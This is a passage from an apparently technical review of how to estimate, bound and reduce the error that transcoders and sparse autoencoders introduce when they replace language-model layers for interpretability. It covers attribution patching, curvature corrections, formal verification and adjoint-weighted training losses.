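Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $M$ at $a$. If the Hessian changes by at most $L_3$ per unit of distance between $a$ and $a + \delta$, the remainder satisfies $|\Phi| \le L_3 \|\delta\|^3 / 6$. Attribution patching keeps only the first term, so its error corresponds to the linearisation error in simulations. In the two-layer example, the three terms are 0.20, 0.01 and 0.

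Zhang and Wang use the ratio of the second term to the first as a *reliability score*:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^{\mathsf T} H \delta|}{2\,|\nabla M(a) \cdot \delta|}.$$

The score is 0.05 in the example. A score near 1 means the curvature term is as large as the estimate and could double or cancel it.

Adding the curvature term to the estimate leaves only $\Phi$ as the error. A program can compute this term without building the whole Hessian by differentiating $\nabla M \cdot \delta$, which gives the vector $H\delta$. This Hessian-vector correction took 2.8 to 2.9 times as long as attribution patching in Zhang and Wang's timings.

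The curvature comes mostly from the layers after the patched component. Across three model families, Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole path to the output was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.04$). Correcting the estimates with the local curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than leaving them uncorrected. For a replacement model, this suggests that examining a transcoder or its MLP alone wouldn't show whether the estimate is reliable.

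Kramár and colleagues had already found two ways that attribution patching can miss important components. One is saturated attention. If a head already gives nearly all its attention to one token, a small change has almost no effect, so the gradient is close to zero, even though a large change could redirect the head completely. They fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using gradients only for the computation that follows.

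The other is cancellation. Suppose a component adds 10 to the output directly and subtracts 9 through later layers, for a total effect of 1. A 10% error in the indirect part changes $-9$ to $-9.9$, and the estimate falls to 0.1. Kramár and colleagues reduce this risk by repeating the backward pass, each time setting the gradient through a different layer to zero, and averaging the estimates' absolute values. They also patch random groups of the remaining components to put a statistical limit on the size of any missed effect. When Zhang and Wang reimplemented the two fixes for attention heads in Pythia-410M, the error fell from 4.4% to 2.9%. The Hessian-vector correction reduced it to 1.0%.

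### How large the errors are

Zhang and Wang tested five model families with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. Besides IOI, their tasks were completing facts and completing a range of years, where the second year has to be later than the first. They swapped names in the IOI prompts and replaced one token at random in the others. These are some of the median relative errors from their general tests:

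| Patched component | Model | Attribution patching | With curvature term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | GPT-2 Small | 5.1% | 1.3% |
| Attention heads | Gemma-2-2B | 7.4% | 0.8% |
| MLP neurons, before the activation function | GPT-2 Small | 32.8% | 12.1% |
| Whole MLP output | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 15.7% |
| Residual stream | GPT-2 Small | 42.1% | 14.2% |

Across models, the correction reduced the median error by 72% to 90% for attention heads and by 56% to 67% for neurons before the activation function. Nanda had similarly found that the approximation worked well for head outputs but badly for the residual stream and the first MLP. The row for the whole MLP output is the most relevant to transcoders, since a transcoder replaces that vector. The uncorrected error there is 45.6%, which suggests that first-order estimates could be inaccurate for transcoders too, although a good transcoder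 may change the MLP output less than switching between two prompts does.

Errors were often larger for the components that mattered most. For the five heads with the largest true effects, Zhang and Wang divided the average error by the range of true effects:

| Model and task | No correction | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
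| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

The five-step version divides $\delta$ into five equal parts and recomputes the gradient and curvature at the start of each. Using $K$ steps makes the bound on the remainder $K^2$ times smaller. This matters for Pythia-410M on IOI, where the patches were so large that a single correction more than doubled the error.

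The factual results are harder to explain. For a smooth network, averaging the gradient at many points between $a$ and $a + \delta$ should approach the exact effect, but averaging at ten points still left an error of 63.9% for Pythia-410M. Curvature therefore may not be the main cause of these errors, and a good result on IOI is weak evidence that the estimates will be accurate on another task.

Attribution patching can underestimate an important component so much that an analysis overlooks it. One head in GPT-2 Small had a true effect on IOI of 0.765, the seventh largest of 144 heads, but attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th. The correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The head's reliability score was 1.32, so a researcher using the score would have known to check that head.

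The score is more useful for choosing which estimates to check than for identifying bad ones. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off.

Zhang and Wang also checked the cubic bound on the remainder, estimating $L_3$ from the curvature at three points between the two activations. The bound held for 82% of head-and-prompt pairs in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. Most of the GPT-2 failures were in the first layer. The bound would always hold with the true $L_3$, but three points can miss a place where the curvature changes faster, so the estimated bound is useful only as a rule of thumb.

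### Correcting estimates with a few exact measurements

Another way to improve the estimates is to measure some of the effects exactly and use the errors to correct the other estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that on a single prompt the errors for many components have the same sign. They patch a small, representative sample of components, take the median error and add it to every estimate they haven't checked. They use their remaining exact measurements on the components with the largest estimated effects.

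The method reduced the average error by 17% to 26% for neurons in Gemma-2-9B and by 14% to 18% in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, compared with using the same computing time only to check the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative. When the median error came instead from components chosen for their large estimates, the average error rose in eight of nine settings.

Errors also recur across prompts. Zhang and colleagues measured the effects of some components on a set of calibration prompts, then used each component's average error to correct its estimated average effect on new prompts. This reduced the error in those averages by 75% to 79% on factual completion, but increased it by 52% for Qwen2.5-7B on IOI, probably because the calibration measurements over-represented prompts with large estimates.

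A similar correction might work for replacement models. A researcher could replace a few MLPs one at a time, measure the exact effects and use them to adjust the other estimates. But Zhang and colleagues tested only isolated heads and neurons and left sparse features to future work.

### Removing layer normalisation

Layer normalisation rescales the residual stream before it enters each sublayer. Because it divides by the spread of the whole vector, a change to one component also changes the values that later layers receive for all the others. Nanda suspected that layer normalisation causes much of the error in attribution patching.

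Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested whether layer normalisation causes these errors by fine-tuning GPT-2 models to work with a fixed scale in its place. They compared attribution patching with activation patching on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, using 480 IOI prompts. Removing normalisation didn't reduce the errors. The average improvement over a fine-tuned model that kept normalisation was $-0.026$ (standard deviation 0.082 across layers), where a positive number would mean smaller errors. The remaining nonlinear parts, such as attention and the MLPs, were apparently enough to cause the errors.

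Normalisation still affects the accuracy of other shortcuts. Researchers often estimate an attention head's direct effect on the logits by freezing the final normalisation factor. Baroni and colleagues found that the average error of this shortcut was 49% of the average size of the true effect in the original GPT-2 Small, and zero in the model without normalisation. Attribution graphs also freeze normalisation factors.

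### Why the results may not transfer to surrogate errors

These tests patched activations from one prompt into the model's run on another, so both the original and the replacement were activations that the model produces from real prompts. A transcoder's error, however, can move the model into a state that no prompt would produce.

*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) gives some evidence on how much this matters. Lee and Heimersheim replaced activations in GPT-2 Small with an SAE's reconstructions and measured the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence. The reconstructions changed the predictions more than random steps of the same length did. Steps along the difference between two real activations usually had effects closer to those of the reconstructions, although this varied by layer. Surrogate errors therefore resemble differences between prompts in the average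 size of their effects, but the comparison doesn't show how well a gradient predicts those effects.

They also scaled up the SAE errors and found that the KL divergence stayed almost flat at first and then rose roughly in a straight line. The KL divergence would follow this pattern even if every logit changed in exact proportion to the error, so the pattern doesn't show that the logits respond nonlinearly.

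KL divergence is a poor choice of $J$ for an adjoint-style estimate. It is zero when the predictions match and positive otherwise, so its gradient at the original model's state is zero. The original-state estimate is therefore zero for any error, like the energy estimate in the Poisson problem. For small errors, KL divergence grows with the square of the error, so the replacement-state estimate is about twice the true value.

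Another difference is that features in a sparse model can switch on or off, which causes the jumps described earlier. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied pairs of SAEs at neighbouring layers, where each SAE keeps only a fixed number of the most active features. In 74% to 89% of cases, setting one feature to zero changed which features the next SAE kept. For one pair in Pythia-70M, feature changes predicted from gradients had a median error of 74% of the true change. Adding the predicted changes to every feature's score and repeating the selection reduced the error to 12%.

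But better predictions of the features did not give better predictions of the output. Li put the predicted feature values back into the model and measured its preference for the correct verb form. The average error was 0.285 logits when the prediction repeated the selection and 0.146 when it didn't. Predicting no change gave an error of 0.237. When a feature switches on or off, the SAE's reconstruction jumps by more than the real activation changes. Normally the reconstruction error changes to compensate, but Li's test held it fixed.

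These jumps are a reason to prefer the replacement-state estimate. Its gradients pass through the original model's smooth layers, and it measures each residual after the transcoder has selected its features. The original-state estimate's gradients pass through the transcoders. Another of Li's tests also supports this preference. The error in predicting the effect of a change across two layers was 5% when the calculation stayed in the model's residual stream, but 88% when it passed through an SAE in between. Li studied SAEs rather than transcoders, so the size of the difference may not be the same for transcoders.

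### Errors in many layers at once

A full replacement model has an error in every layer, and these errors interact. Suppose the output is $xy$, with $x = y = 1$, and both numbers are too large by 0.1. Each error alone changes the output by 0.1, but together they change it by 0.21. The extra 0.01 comes from their interaction. In a network, the interaction term for layers $i$ and $j$ is $\delta_i^{\mathsf T} H_{ij} \delta_j$. A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs of layers, and their interactions may add up or cancel. Zhang and Wang give no bound for errors in several layers, because the interactions can grow with depth. In perturbation tests, Ameisen and colleagues likewise found that discrepancies compound from layer to layer.

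An estimate can include the interactions without calculating each pair. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, study patches at a single place and take the gradient halfway between the two activations, which removes all the second-order error. In the two-layer example, the gradient at 1.05 predicts a change of exactly 0.21.

The same idea extends to all the layers together. A program could run the local replacement model with every error term at half strength, take one backward pass and multiply each gradient by the full error. The sum of these products would include every pairwise interaction and leave out only cubic or higher terms, provided no features switch on or off. Each interaction would be split equally between the two layers involved. The method follows from the midpoint rule for integrals, but nobody appears to have tried it on a replacement model.

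### The missing experiment

To test the estimator, a researcher would compare its predictions with exact output errors on prompts not used to train the transcoders or choose the method. The output could be the refusal log-odds just before the first answer token. For each prompt, running both models gives the true error $E$, and a few more passes give the replacement-state, original-state and midpoint estimates. The effectivity index of each estimate $\eta$ is $\eta / E$.

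The average index could be 1, the ideal value, even if half the prompts had an index of 0 and the other half an index of 2. The researcher should therefore report the spread and how often the estimate has the wrong sign. Because the index is unreliable when $E$ is close to zero, the researcher should also set a minimum size for $E$ in advance and report the absolute error $|\eta - E|$ for every prompt.

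The experiment should start with one replaced layer and then add more. With one layer, errors in the estimate come from curvature and jumps. If the index is close to 1 for each layer alone but not for all of them together, interactions between layers are probably the cause. A researcher could still use the estimates to study layers one at a time.

Shrinking the transcoder errors would help show whether an estimate's mistake comes from curvature or jumps. If the program replaces an MLP's output with a value halfway between the MLP's and the transcoder's, the mistake should fall to about a quarter for a one-sided estimate and about an eighth for a midpoint estimate. If it falls much more slowly, features may be switching on or off, or the transcoder errors may still be too large for a Taylor expansion to be useful.

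Because mistakes in different layers can cancel, the researcher should also compare each layer's estimated contribution with the exact split on a smaller set of prompts. The two methods divide interactions differently, so their results may differ somewhat even when the total is right. But if they often disagree about which layers matter most, the estimate would be a poor guide to which transcoders to improve.

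## From estimates to guarantees over a set of inputs

A direct comparison of the two models and an adjoint-style estimate both cover only the prompts that were tested. To make a claim about untested prompts, a researcher can draw a random sample and make a statistical statement about the distribution it came from, or choose a region of inputs and prove that the error stays below a limit everywhere inside it. A proof holds even for inputs an attacker picks from that region, but current proofs handle only small regions and small parts of a language model.

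### Sampling from a distribution

Count a prompt as a failure if the replacement's refusal log-odds differ from the original's by more than 1. Suppose a researcher tests 3,000 independent prompts and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were $p$, the chance of that result would be $(1-p)^{3000}$, which falls to 5% at

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.001.$$

The failure rate is therefore at most about 0.1% at 95% confidence. This method sets the limit too low in at most 5% of such tests. In general, $n$ prompts without a failure give a limit of about $3/n$, so showing that fewer than one prompt in a million fails would take about three million prompts. One failure among the 3,000 would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

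The researcher can't have used the prompts to train or choose the replacement, and the prompts have to be independent. Three thousand variations on thirty templates may contain much less information than 3,000 separate prompts. The limit also applies only to the distribution that the prompts came from, and someone writing a new jailbreak isn't drawing from that distribution. Even within that distribution, a failure rate of 0.1% leaves about a thousand failures in every million prompts for an attacker to find.

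For averages, researchers often use Hoeffding's inequality. If a quantity always lies in a range of width $\Delta$, then with probability at least $1 - \alpha$ its true mean exceeds the mean of $n$ independent samples by at most $\Delta\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha)/(2n)}$. This bound holds for any distribution within the range, which makes it loose for rare events. For 3,000 prompts without a failure, it gives an upper limit of 2.2% on the failure rate, instead of 0.1%.

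*When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* uses the inequality and an SAE to bound a language model's average loss. The bound is the sum of the measured loss with the SAE inserted, the measured gap between that loss and the original model's, an allowance for features that did not appear during calibration, and margins for sampling error. With 10,000 text samples, the bound for an SAE at layer 30 of Llama-3-8B was 7.9 bits per token, compared with about 5.3 for the model's own loss and 17.0 for uniform guessing. At layer 4, inserting the SAE changed the loss by 10.4 bits, and no number of samples could have brought the bound below 17.0. These bounds apply to average loss on web text and do not cover refusal.

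*Certified Circuits* (2026) uses random sampling to give a guarantee over a region of inputs. Its method, randomised smoothing, repeats a procedure on many randomly altered copies of an input and keeps the most common result. With a chosen level of confidence, that result stays the same for every input within a certain distance of the original input. The guarantee applies to the smoothed procedure, which may give a different answer from the unsmoothed one.

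### Enclosing every output

A neural network verifier takes a network, a set of inputs and a property, and tries to prove that every input in the set gives an output with that property. Because it can't run the network on infinitely many inputs, it computes a simpler set that contains all the possible outputs and checks whether every point in that set has the property.

The simplest enclosures are intervals. Suppose an input $x$ lies between −1 and 1. The original layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, which is $x$ when $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise, and the surrogate computes $x/2$. The two outputs lie in $[0, 1]$ and $[-0.5, 0.5]$, and subtracting these intervals gives $[-0.5, 1.5]$. The true difference lies between 0 and 0.5. Interval arithmetic gives a wider range because it doesn't account for both layers receiving the same $x$.

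A *zonotope* keeps track of such connections. It is the set of points

$$c + \beta_1 G_1 + \dots + \beta_p G_p, \qquad -1 \le \beta_i \le 1,$$

where $c$ and the $G_i$ are fixed vectors. A linear layer turns one zonotope into another exactly. For a nonlinear function, the verifier uses a straight line plus an error interval. Between −1 and 1, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is always within $1/4$ of the line $x/2 + 1/4$. Subtracting the surrogate's $x/2$ leaves $1/4 \pm 1/4$, which is the correct range of 0 to 0.5.

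Enclosures are usually less exact than this. The same line and error interval would allow $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ itself to be as low as −0.5, although it is never negative. The verifier can fix this by splitting the input range at zero, because ReLU is exactly linear on each side. Repeated splitting, called *branch and bound*, can make the result as tight as necessary for a ReLU network, but the number of cases may double with each neuron that the verifier splits. If time runs out first, the property remains unproven but may still be true.

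Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how 13 tools performed on a shared set of problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a GPU. The largest network had 138 million parameters, slightly more than GPT-2 Small, but the vision transformers in the ViT benchmark had at most 76,000. A new specification format allows one query to refer to several networks, which is needed to compare a model with its replacement. Not every tool gives a proof. One offers probabilistic guarantees for larger networks, and another infers that a property holds when its search finds no counterexample, although the search could miss one. Many of the algorithms also assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round numbers when they run a network.

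When two networks are similar, a verifier can bound their difference more tightly by tracking it from the start than by bounding each network separately and subtracting. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) bounds this difference at every layer, alongside the outputs of each network. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) gives the example of two copies of one network, where tracking the difference gives exactly zero but subtracting separate bounds would leave a range of possible differences.

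### Verifying the replacement of one layer

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) apply verification to published SAEs and transcoders for language models. They first show that slightly paraphrasing a sentence can change many of a surrogate's most active features. They then ask how far the surrogate's output can be from the output it is meant to reproduce.

They call a transcoder *δ-equivalent* to an MLP on a set $\mathcal H$ if no coordinate of the two outputs ever differs by more than $\delta$:

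$$\max_i \big| \mathrm{MLP}(h)_i - \mathrm{TC}(h)_i \big| \le \delta \qquad \text{for every } h \text{ in } \mathcal H.$$

For an SAE, $h$ itself replaces $\mathrm{MLP}(h)$. Ladner and Althoff check the condition by building a *difference network*, which sends the same $h$ through both parts and subtracts the results. A standard verifier can then try to enclose the difference network's output in a box from $-\delta$ to $\delta$.

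For each sentence, $\mathcal H$ is the smallest box that contains the layer's activations at a later word across paraphrases made by replacing earlier words with synonyms. The box also contains many combinations of values that no sentence would produce, so the worst point in it may be unrealistic.

GPT-2's transcoders have 24,576 features per layer, and carrying a zonotope through all of them would take a lot of memory. But a transcoder has only one nonlinear step, so the verifier can compute the exact range of each feature's input, replace the feature's activation function with a line and an error interval, and multiply the encoder, the slopes of these lines and the decoder into a single 768-by-768 matrix. On a laptop, the median time to check one sentence at one layer was about 1.4 minutes.

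Let $\delta^*$ be the smallest value for which δ-equivalence is true. An attack that searches the box for a large difference gives a lower bound on $\delta^*$, because it finds an actual point where the difference occurs. A successful proof gives an upper bound. These are the medians for the SAE at layer 1 of Llama 3.2 1B:

| Change to the sentence | Lower bound from attack | Verified upper bound |
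|---|---|---|
| One word replaced by a synonym | 0.055 | 0.225 |
| All content words before the target replaced | 0.097 | 0.727 |
| Sentence rephrased by a language model | 0.187 | 1.935 |

The upper bound is about four times the lower bound for the smallest change and about ten times for the largest. The proof becomes looser as the box grows, partly because this SAE keeps only its 32 most active features, and in a larger box almost any feature might be among them.

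For GPT-2's SAE at layer 1, Ladner and Althoff verified a bound below 1. Both the bounds and the differences that the attacks found grew in later layers, so looser proofs can't fully explain the larger bounds. Because the bounds are absolute, some of the growth may reflect larger activations in later layers. The gap was generally larger for transcoders than for SAEs, which have the easier task of reproducing their own input.

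They also fine-tuned GPT-2's layer-6 SAE with a loss that penalises both the size of the enclosed difference set and the ordinary reconstruction error. This reduced the median verified bound by about 90%. The average number of active features fell from 74 to 14, and ordinary reconstruction worsened slightly. The median bound was still about 50 per coordinate, even though the median box extended at most 0.69 from its centre in any coordinate. The benefit also depended on the size of the region. In a test with fixed-radius boxes, training reduced the median bound from 320 to 95 at a radius of 0.1, but raised it from 11 to 30 at a radius of 0.01.

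A small difference doesn't guarantee a stable explanation either. After training, the verifier could prove for only two or three of the 20 most active features that they would stay in the top 20 throughout the box. Ladner and Althoff attribute this partly to the language model, whose next-token prediction changed for 21% of the one-word paraphrases.

Each of these proofs assumes that the layer's input lies in a box built from sampled activations. To prove a result about the whole model, the verifier would have to start from a set of input sentences and show that every block's possible outputs fit inside the next block's box. Ladner and Althoff propose this but haven't achieved it. At layer 6 of GPT-2, their box is about five times too small. Enlarging it would loosen the proof for that layer and might require larger boxes in every later layer. Ladner and Althoff suggest using more computation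 for each proof or retraining the language model to be more robust.

### Circuits and compact proofs

Researchers have verified complete explanations for smaller networks. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, study circuits in image classifiers. A *circuit* is the part of a network that supposedly produces some behaviour, and researchers test it by patching everything else with fixed values. Hadad and colleagues provide three kinds of guarantee:

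- *Input robustness*: the circuit's output stays within a tolerance of the full network's for every image in a region around the test images.
- *Patching robustness*: the outputs still agree when the replaced activations take any values that the network could produce on a region of inputs.
- *Minimality*: the circuit contains no unnecessary parts, in one of four senses of increasing strength.

Minimality has to be defined in several ways because parts of a circuit can cancel each other. If a circuit adds $x$, $y$ and $-y$, removing $y$ or $-y$ alone changes the output, so each looks necessary, but removing both leaves the output unchanged. Hadad and colleagues prove that a simple search avoids this problem if adding parts to a valid circuit never makes it invalid, and they give conditions under which this holds.

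To verify input robustness, they joined the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input and bounded the difference between their logits. They compared the verified circuits with circuits from a search that checked only sampled inputs. Across four image datasets, 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits checked by sampling were robust throughout the region, compared with 100% of the verified ones, which were only slightly larger. Verification took between 3 and 50 minutes per circuit on average, while sampling took less than half a second.

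A *compact proof* uses an explanation of how a model works to prove something about it with less computation than testing every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Running a model on all of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs proves its exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92%. The models work mainly by attending to larger numbers and copying them. A proof that used part of this structure needed about four million times less computation than testing every input and guaranteed an average accuracy of at least 95.3%. An even shorter proof guaranteed only 70%.

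More faithful explanations gave tighter bounds, so the bound is also a test of the explanation. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) uses tightness and proof length to test explanations of networks that learn to combine elements of a mathematical group. The main obstacle Gross and colleagues found is that an explanation leaves small errors with no known pattern. A proof has to cover the case where these errors combine in the worst possible way, and over several steps this can make the bound useless.

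*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) encounters the same obstacle in a small language model. A *crosscoder* is a relative of the SAE that reconstructs several layers from one shared list of features. If $\varepsilon_l$ bounds the reconstruction error at layer $l$, the proof uses

$$\varepsilon_l = K_l \, \varepsilon_{l-1} + (\text{new error in layer } l),$$

where $K_l$ is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch any difference. If $K_l$ were 2 in each of 12 layers, the proof would have to allow an initial error to grow 4,096 times. The paper obtains a useful bound for a single MLP layer but not for the whole model. Like the stability constants in simulations, $K_l$ is a worst-case factor that ignores which output matters.

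### Bounding one weighted sum

As Shi and colleagues point out, attributions computed through transcoders carry no bound on the transcoders' error. δ-equivalence could supply one, but it limits every coordinate, whereas a claim about refusal depends on one weighted sum. Let $d(h) = \mathrm{MLP}(h) - \mathrm{TC}(h)$ and let $g$ be the readout. A per-coordinate bound of $\delta$ implies only that

$$|g \cdot d(h)| \le \delta \sum_i |g_i|.$$

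GPT-2 Small has 768 coordinates. If $g$ has length 1 and entries of equal size, each entry is $\pm 1/\sqrt{768}$ and their absolute values sum to $\sqrt{768} \approx 27.7$. A per-coordinate bound of 1 therefore guarantees only that the readout error is at most about 27.7, even if the actual errors almost cancel.

A goal-oriented query would ask the verifier for the range of $g \cdot d(h)$ directly. The only change to the difference network is a final linear layer with weights $g$, which reduces its output to one number. Ladner and Althoff don't do this, but the gain follows from the form of their enclosure,

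$$d(h) = Mh + q + s, \qquad |s_j| \le \sigma_j,$$

where $M$ and $q$ are known and $s$ is the error from replacing curves with lines. If the box has centre $c$ and half-widths $\epsilon_i$, then

$$\big| g \cdot d(h) - g \cdot (Mc + q) \big| \le \sum_i \epsilon_i \Big| \sum_j g_j M_{ji} \Big| + \sum_j |g_j| \, \sigma_j.$$

Bounding each coordinate first would put the absolute value inside the sum over $j$, so the terms could no longer cancel. For example, suppose $h$ is a single number between −1 and 1, $d(h) = (h, -h)$ and $g = (1, 1)/\sqrt 2$. Each coordinate can be as large as 1, so the per-coordinate bound on the readout error is $\sqrt 2$. The direct calculation gives the correct value, zero.

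The last term in the inequality doesn't account for cancellation, because it treats the errors in different coordinates as unrelated. But in a transcoder, many of these errors come from the features. If feature $f$ has an error of at most $\tau_f$ and decoder vector $v_f$, the verifier can use $\sum_f \tau_f \, |g \cdot v_f|$ for the transcoder's part of the term. A feature then adds nothing if its decoder vector points in a direction that doesn't affect the readout. This doesn't help if the surrogate's errors are aligned with $g$, but the direct bound will also be large in that case.

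### Bounding the adjoint weights too

A fixed $g$ is enough for a linear probe on the layer's output. For an output at the end of the model, $g$ must be the adjoint weight, which changes with the input.

Using the weight from one prompt can give a false bound. In the earlier example where the second layer squares its input, suppose the original model's middle state ranges from 0.9 to 1.1, and the replacement's is always 0.1 higher. The averaged slope between two states is their sum, so it ranges from 1.9 to 2.3, and the first layer's error can change the output by up to 0.23. The averaged slope for the prompt in that example, 2.1, would give a bound of only 0.21.

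The verifier therefore has to enclose the weights over the whole region. Write the averaged weight as $\bar z = z_0 + \Delta z$, where $z_0$ is fixed and $|\Delta z_i| \le \rho_i$ throughout the region. If $|r_i| \le \delta_i$ for the layer's residual $r$, then

$$|\bar z \cdot r| \le \max |z_0 \cdot r| + \sum_i \rho_i \delta_i.$$

A goal-oriented query can bound the maximum over the region. Adding these bounds for all the layers gives a bound on the output error. The boxes would have to contain the states of both models, because the averaged weights depend on every point between those states.

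The second term can easily be larger than the first. Let $z_0$ be an evenly spread unit vector with 768 entries, let every $\delta_i$ be 1, and suppose each weight can vary by 10% of its size. The second term is then $0.1 \times 27.7 \approx 2.8$. If the query gave a proven limit of 2 for the first term, the layer's bound would be 4.8. Like the product bounds used in simulations, the second term does not account for cancellation.

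Uncertainty in the weights also accumulates as they are calculated backward from the output. If a weight is the product of 12 slopes and each slope can vary by 10% up or down, the product can be anywhere from 0.28 to 3.1 times its central value.

One way to limit this growth is to treat several layers together. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, take the Jacobian of a whole stack of layers at one input, build a zonotope from its largest columns, and put everything else into a remainder. They use this to check whether an attention head keeps attending most to the same token when the input changes slightly. On GPT-2 Medium, the method certified 41% of cases, while a search for counterexamples found none in 91%. Each input took about 45 minutes. For results across several layers, they estimate the remainder by sampling and multiply it by a safety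 factor, so these results are proofs only if the factor is large enough.

A goal-oriented proof would be easiest to try at a late layer. After the last MLP, for example, only the final normalisation makes the weights of a logit difference vary. But Ladner and Althoff found the largest differences between the surrogates and the model in late layers, so the residuals there would be harder to keep small.

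## Training a replacement model towards the chosen quantity

An adaptive mesh has small cells where the weighted residual is large. A researcher could distribute a replacement model's limited capacity the same way, by averaging the size of each layer's contribution $z \cdot r$ over the prompts in the operating domain and giving more features or more training to the transcoders with the largest averages. Nobody appears to have published this for a language model, but several groups have used a model's outputs or gradients to train SAEs.

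### A loss with adjoint weights

Within one layer, a researcher can redirect capacity by replacing the usual training loss, the average squared error, with the average square of the layer's contribution to the output error:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{sq}} = \mathbb E\,\|r\|^2, \qquad \mathcal L_z = \mathbb E\,(z \cdot r)^2.$$

For the weights $z = (0.1, 2)$, the two losses treat these residuals very differently:

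| Residual | Squared error | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$ | 1 | 0.01 |
| $(0, 1)$ | 1 | 4 |
| $(1, -0.05)$ | 1.0025 | 0 |

The weighted loss is different for the first two residuals, which have the same squared error. But it is zero for the third, even though both entries are wrong. For any one token, the loss doesn't penalise a residual perpendicular to $z$, so in GPT-2 Small it leaves 767 of the 768 dimensions unconstrained.

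The difference matters most when the surrogate has little capacity. Suppose again that the two entries have variances of 100 and 1, and that the surrogate can represent only one of them. Leaving out the first adds 100 to the squared error, while leaving out the second adds 1, so ordinary training keeps the first. In the weighted loss, leaving out the first adds $0.01 \times 100 = 1$ and leaving out the second adds $4 \times 1 = 4$, so training keeps the second. Switching to the weighted loss therefore lowers the unexplained share of the output's variance from 80% to 20%, but raises the FVU from 1% to 99%. With the combined loss $\alpha \mathcal L_{\text{sq}} + \beta \mathcal L_z$, training keeps the second entry only if $\beta$ is more than 33 times $\alpha$.

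When a surrogate replaces several layers, the program should square the layers' error contributions before adding them, so that training can't lower the loss by making one layer's error offset another's.

A researcher could instead insert the surrogate, run the rest of the model and train on the actual error in $J$, which includes the curvature that a gradient leaves out. But if the surrogate replaces only one layer, the program can compute $z$ once per prompt at the original model's state and store it, so training doesn't need to run the language model again. If the program computed $z$ at the replacement model's state, it would have to recompute $z$ as that state changed during training. It would also have to treat $z$ as a constant, because otherwise training could lower the loss by moving the model to states where the gradient is small.

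### End-to-end, gradient-based and decoder-preserving SAEs

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to preserve the model's output. They inserted the SAE's reconstruction into GPT-2 Small, ran the remaining layers with their weights frozen, and minimised the KL divergence from the original predictions plus a sparsity penalty. This loss did not penalise errors in the reconstructed activations themselves. A second version added the squared error in the activations of all later layers to the loss.

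These three SAEs, all inserted before layer 6, increased the model's loss by similar amounts:

| Training objective, besides sparsity | Active features per token | Features in use | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction at the same layer | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| KL divergence | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| KL divergence and later-layer reconstruction | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

With the same number of active features, both end-to-end versions increased the loss by less than 45% of the increase caused by the ordinary SAE. They took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train, but giving the ordinary SAE twice as much data or a larger dictionary didn't noticeably help it. Deshpande cites later work by Adam Karvonen in which a short fine-tune on KL divergence and squared error recovered much of the benefit with less computation.

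KL training is closely related to the weighted loss. If $\delta_t$ is a small error in the logit of token $t$, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) \approx \tfrac12 \Big[ \sum_t p_t \delta_t^2 - \Big(\sum_t p_t \delta_t\Big)^2 \Big].$$

KL training treats every logit as a quantity of interest, with more weight on likely tokens. If only one logit is wrong, by a small amount $\delta$, the penalty is about $\tfrac12 p(1-p)\delta^2$, where $p$ is the token's probability. An error in the logit of a token with probability 0.5 therefore adds about 250 times as much to the loss as the same error for a token with probability 0.001. As a result, KL training on ordinary text does little to correct errors on rare dangerous answers.

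Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, kept the reconstruction loss and used gradients to choose which features are active. Their SAE ranks feature $i$ by

$$a_i \big(1 + \beta\, |v_i \cdot \nabla \mathcal L|\big),$$

where $a_i$ is the feature's value before selection, $v_i$ its decoder vector and $\nabla \mathcal L$ the gradient of the model's next-token loss. It keeps the $k$ highest-ranked features. Training then improves the reconstruction using features that affect the prediction.

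To justify the method, they perturbed GPT-2's activations in random directions. The length of a perturbation was only weakly correlated with the change in loss, and the effect could vary a thousandfold with direction. The gradient times the perturbation was a better predictor, especially for small perturbations and later layers. They chose not to put gradients into the SAE's loss because they found this unstable and compute-intensive.

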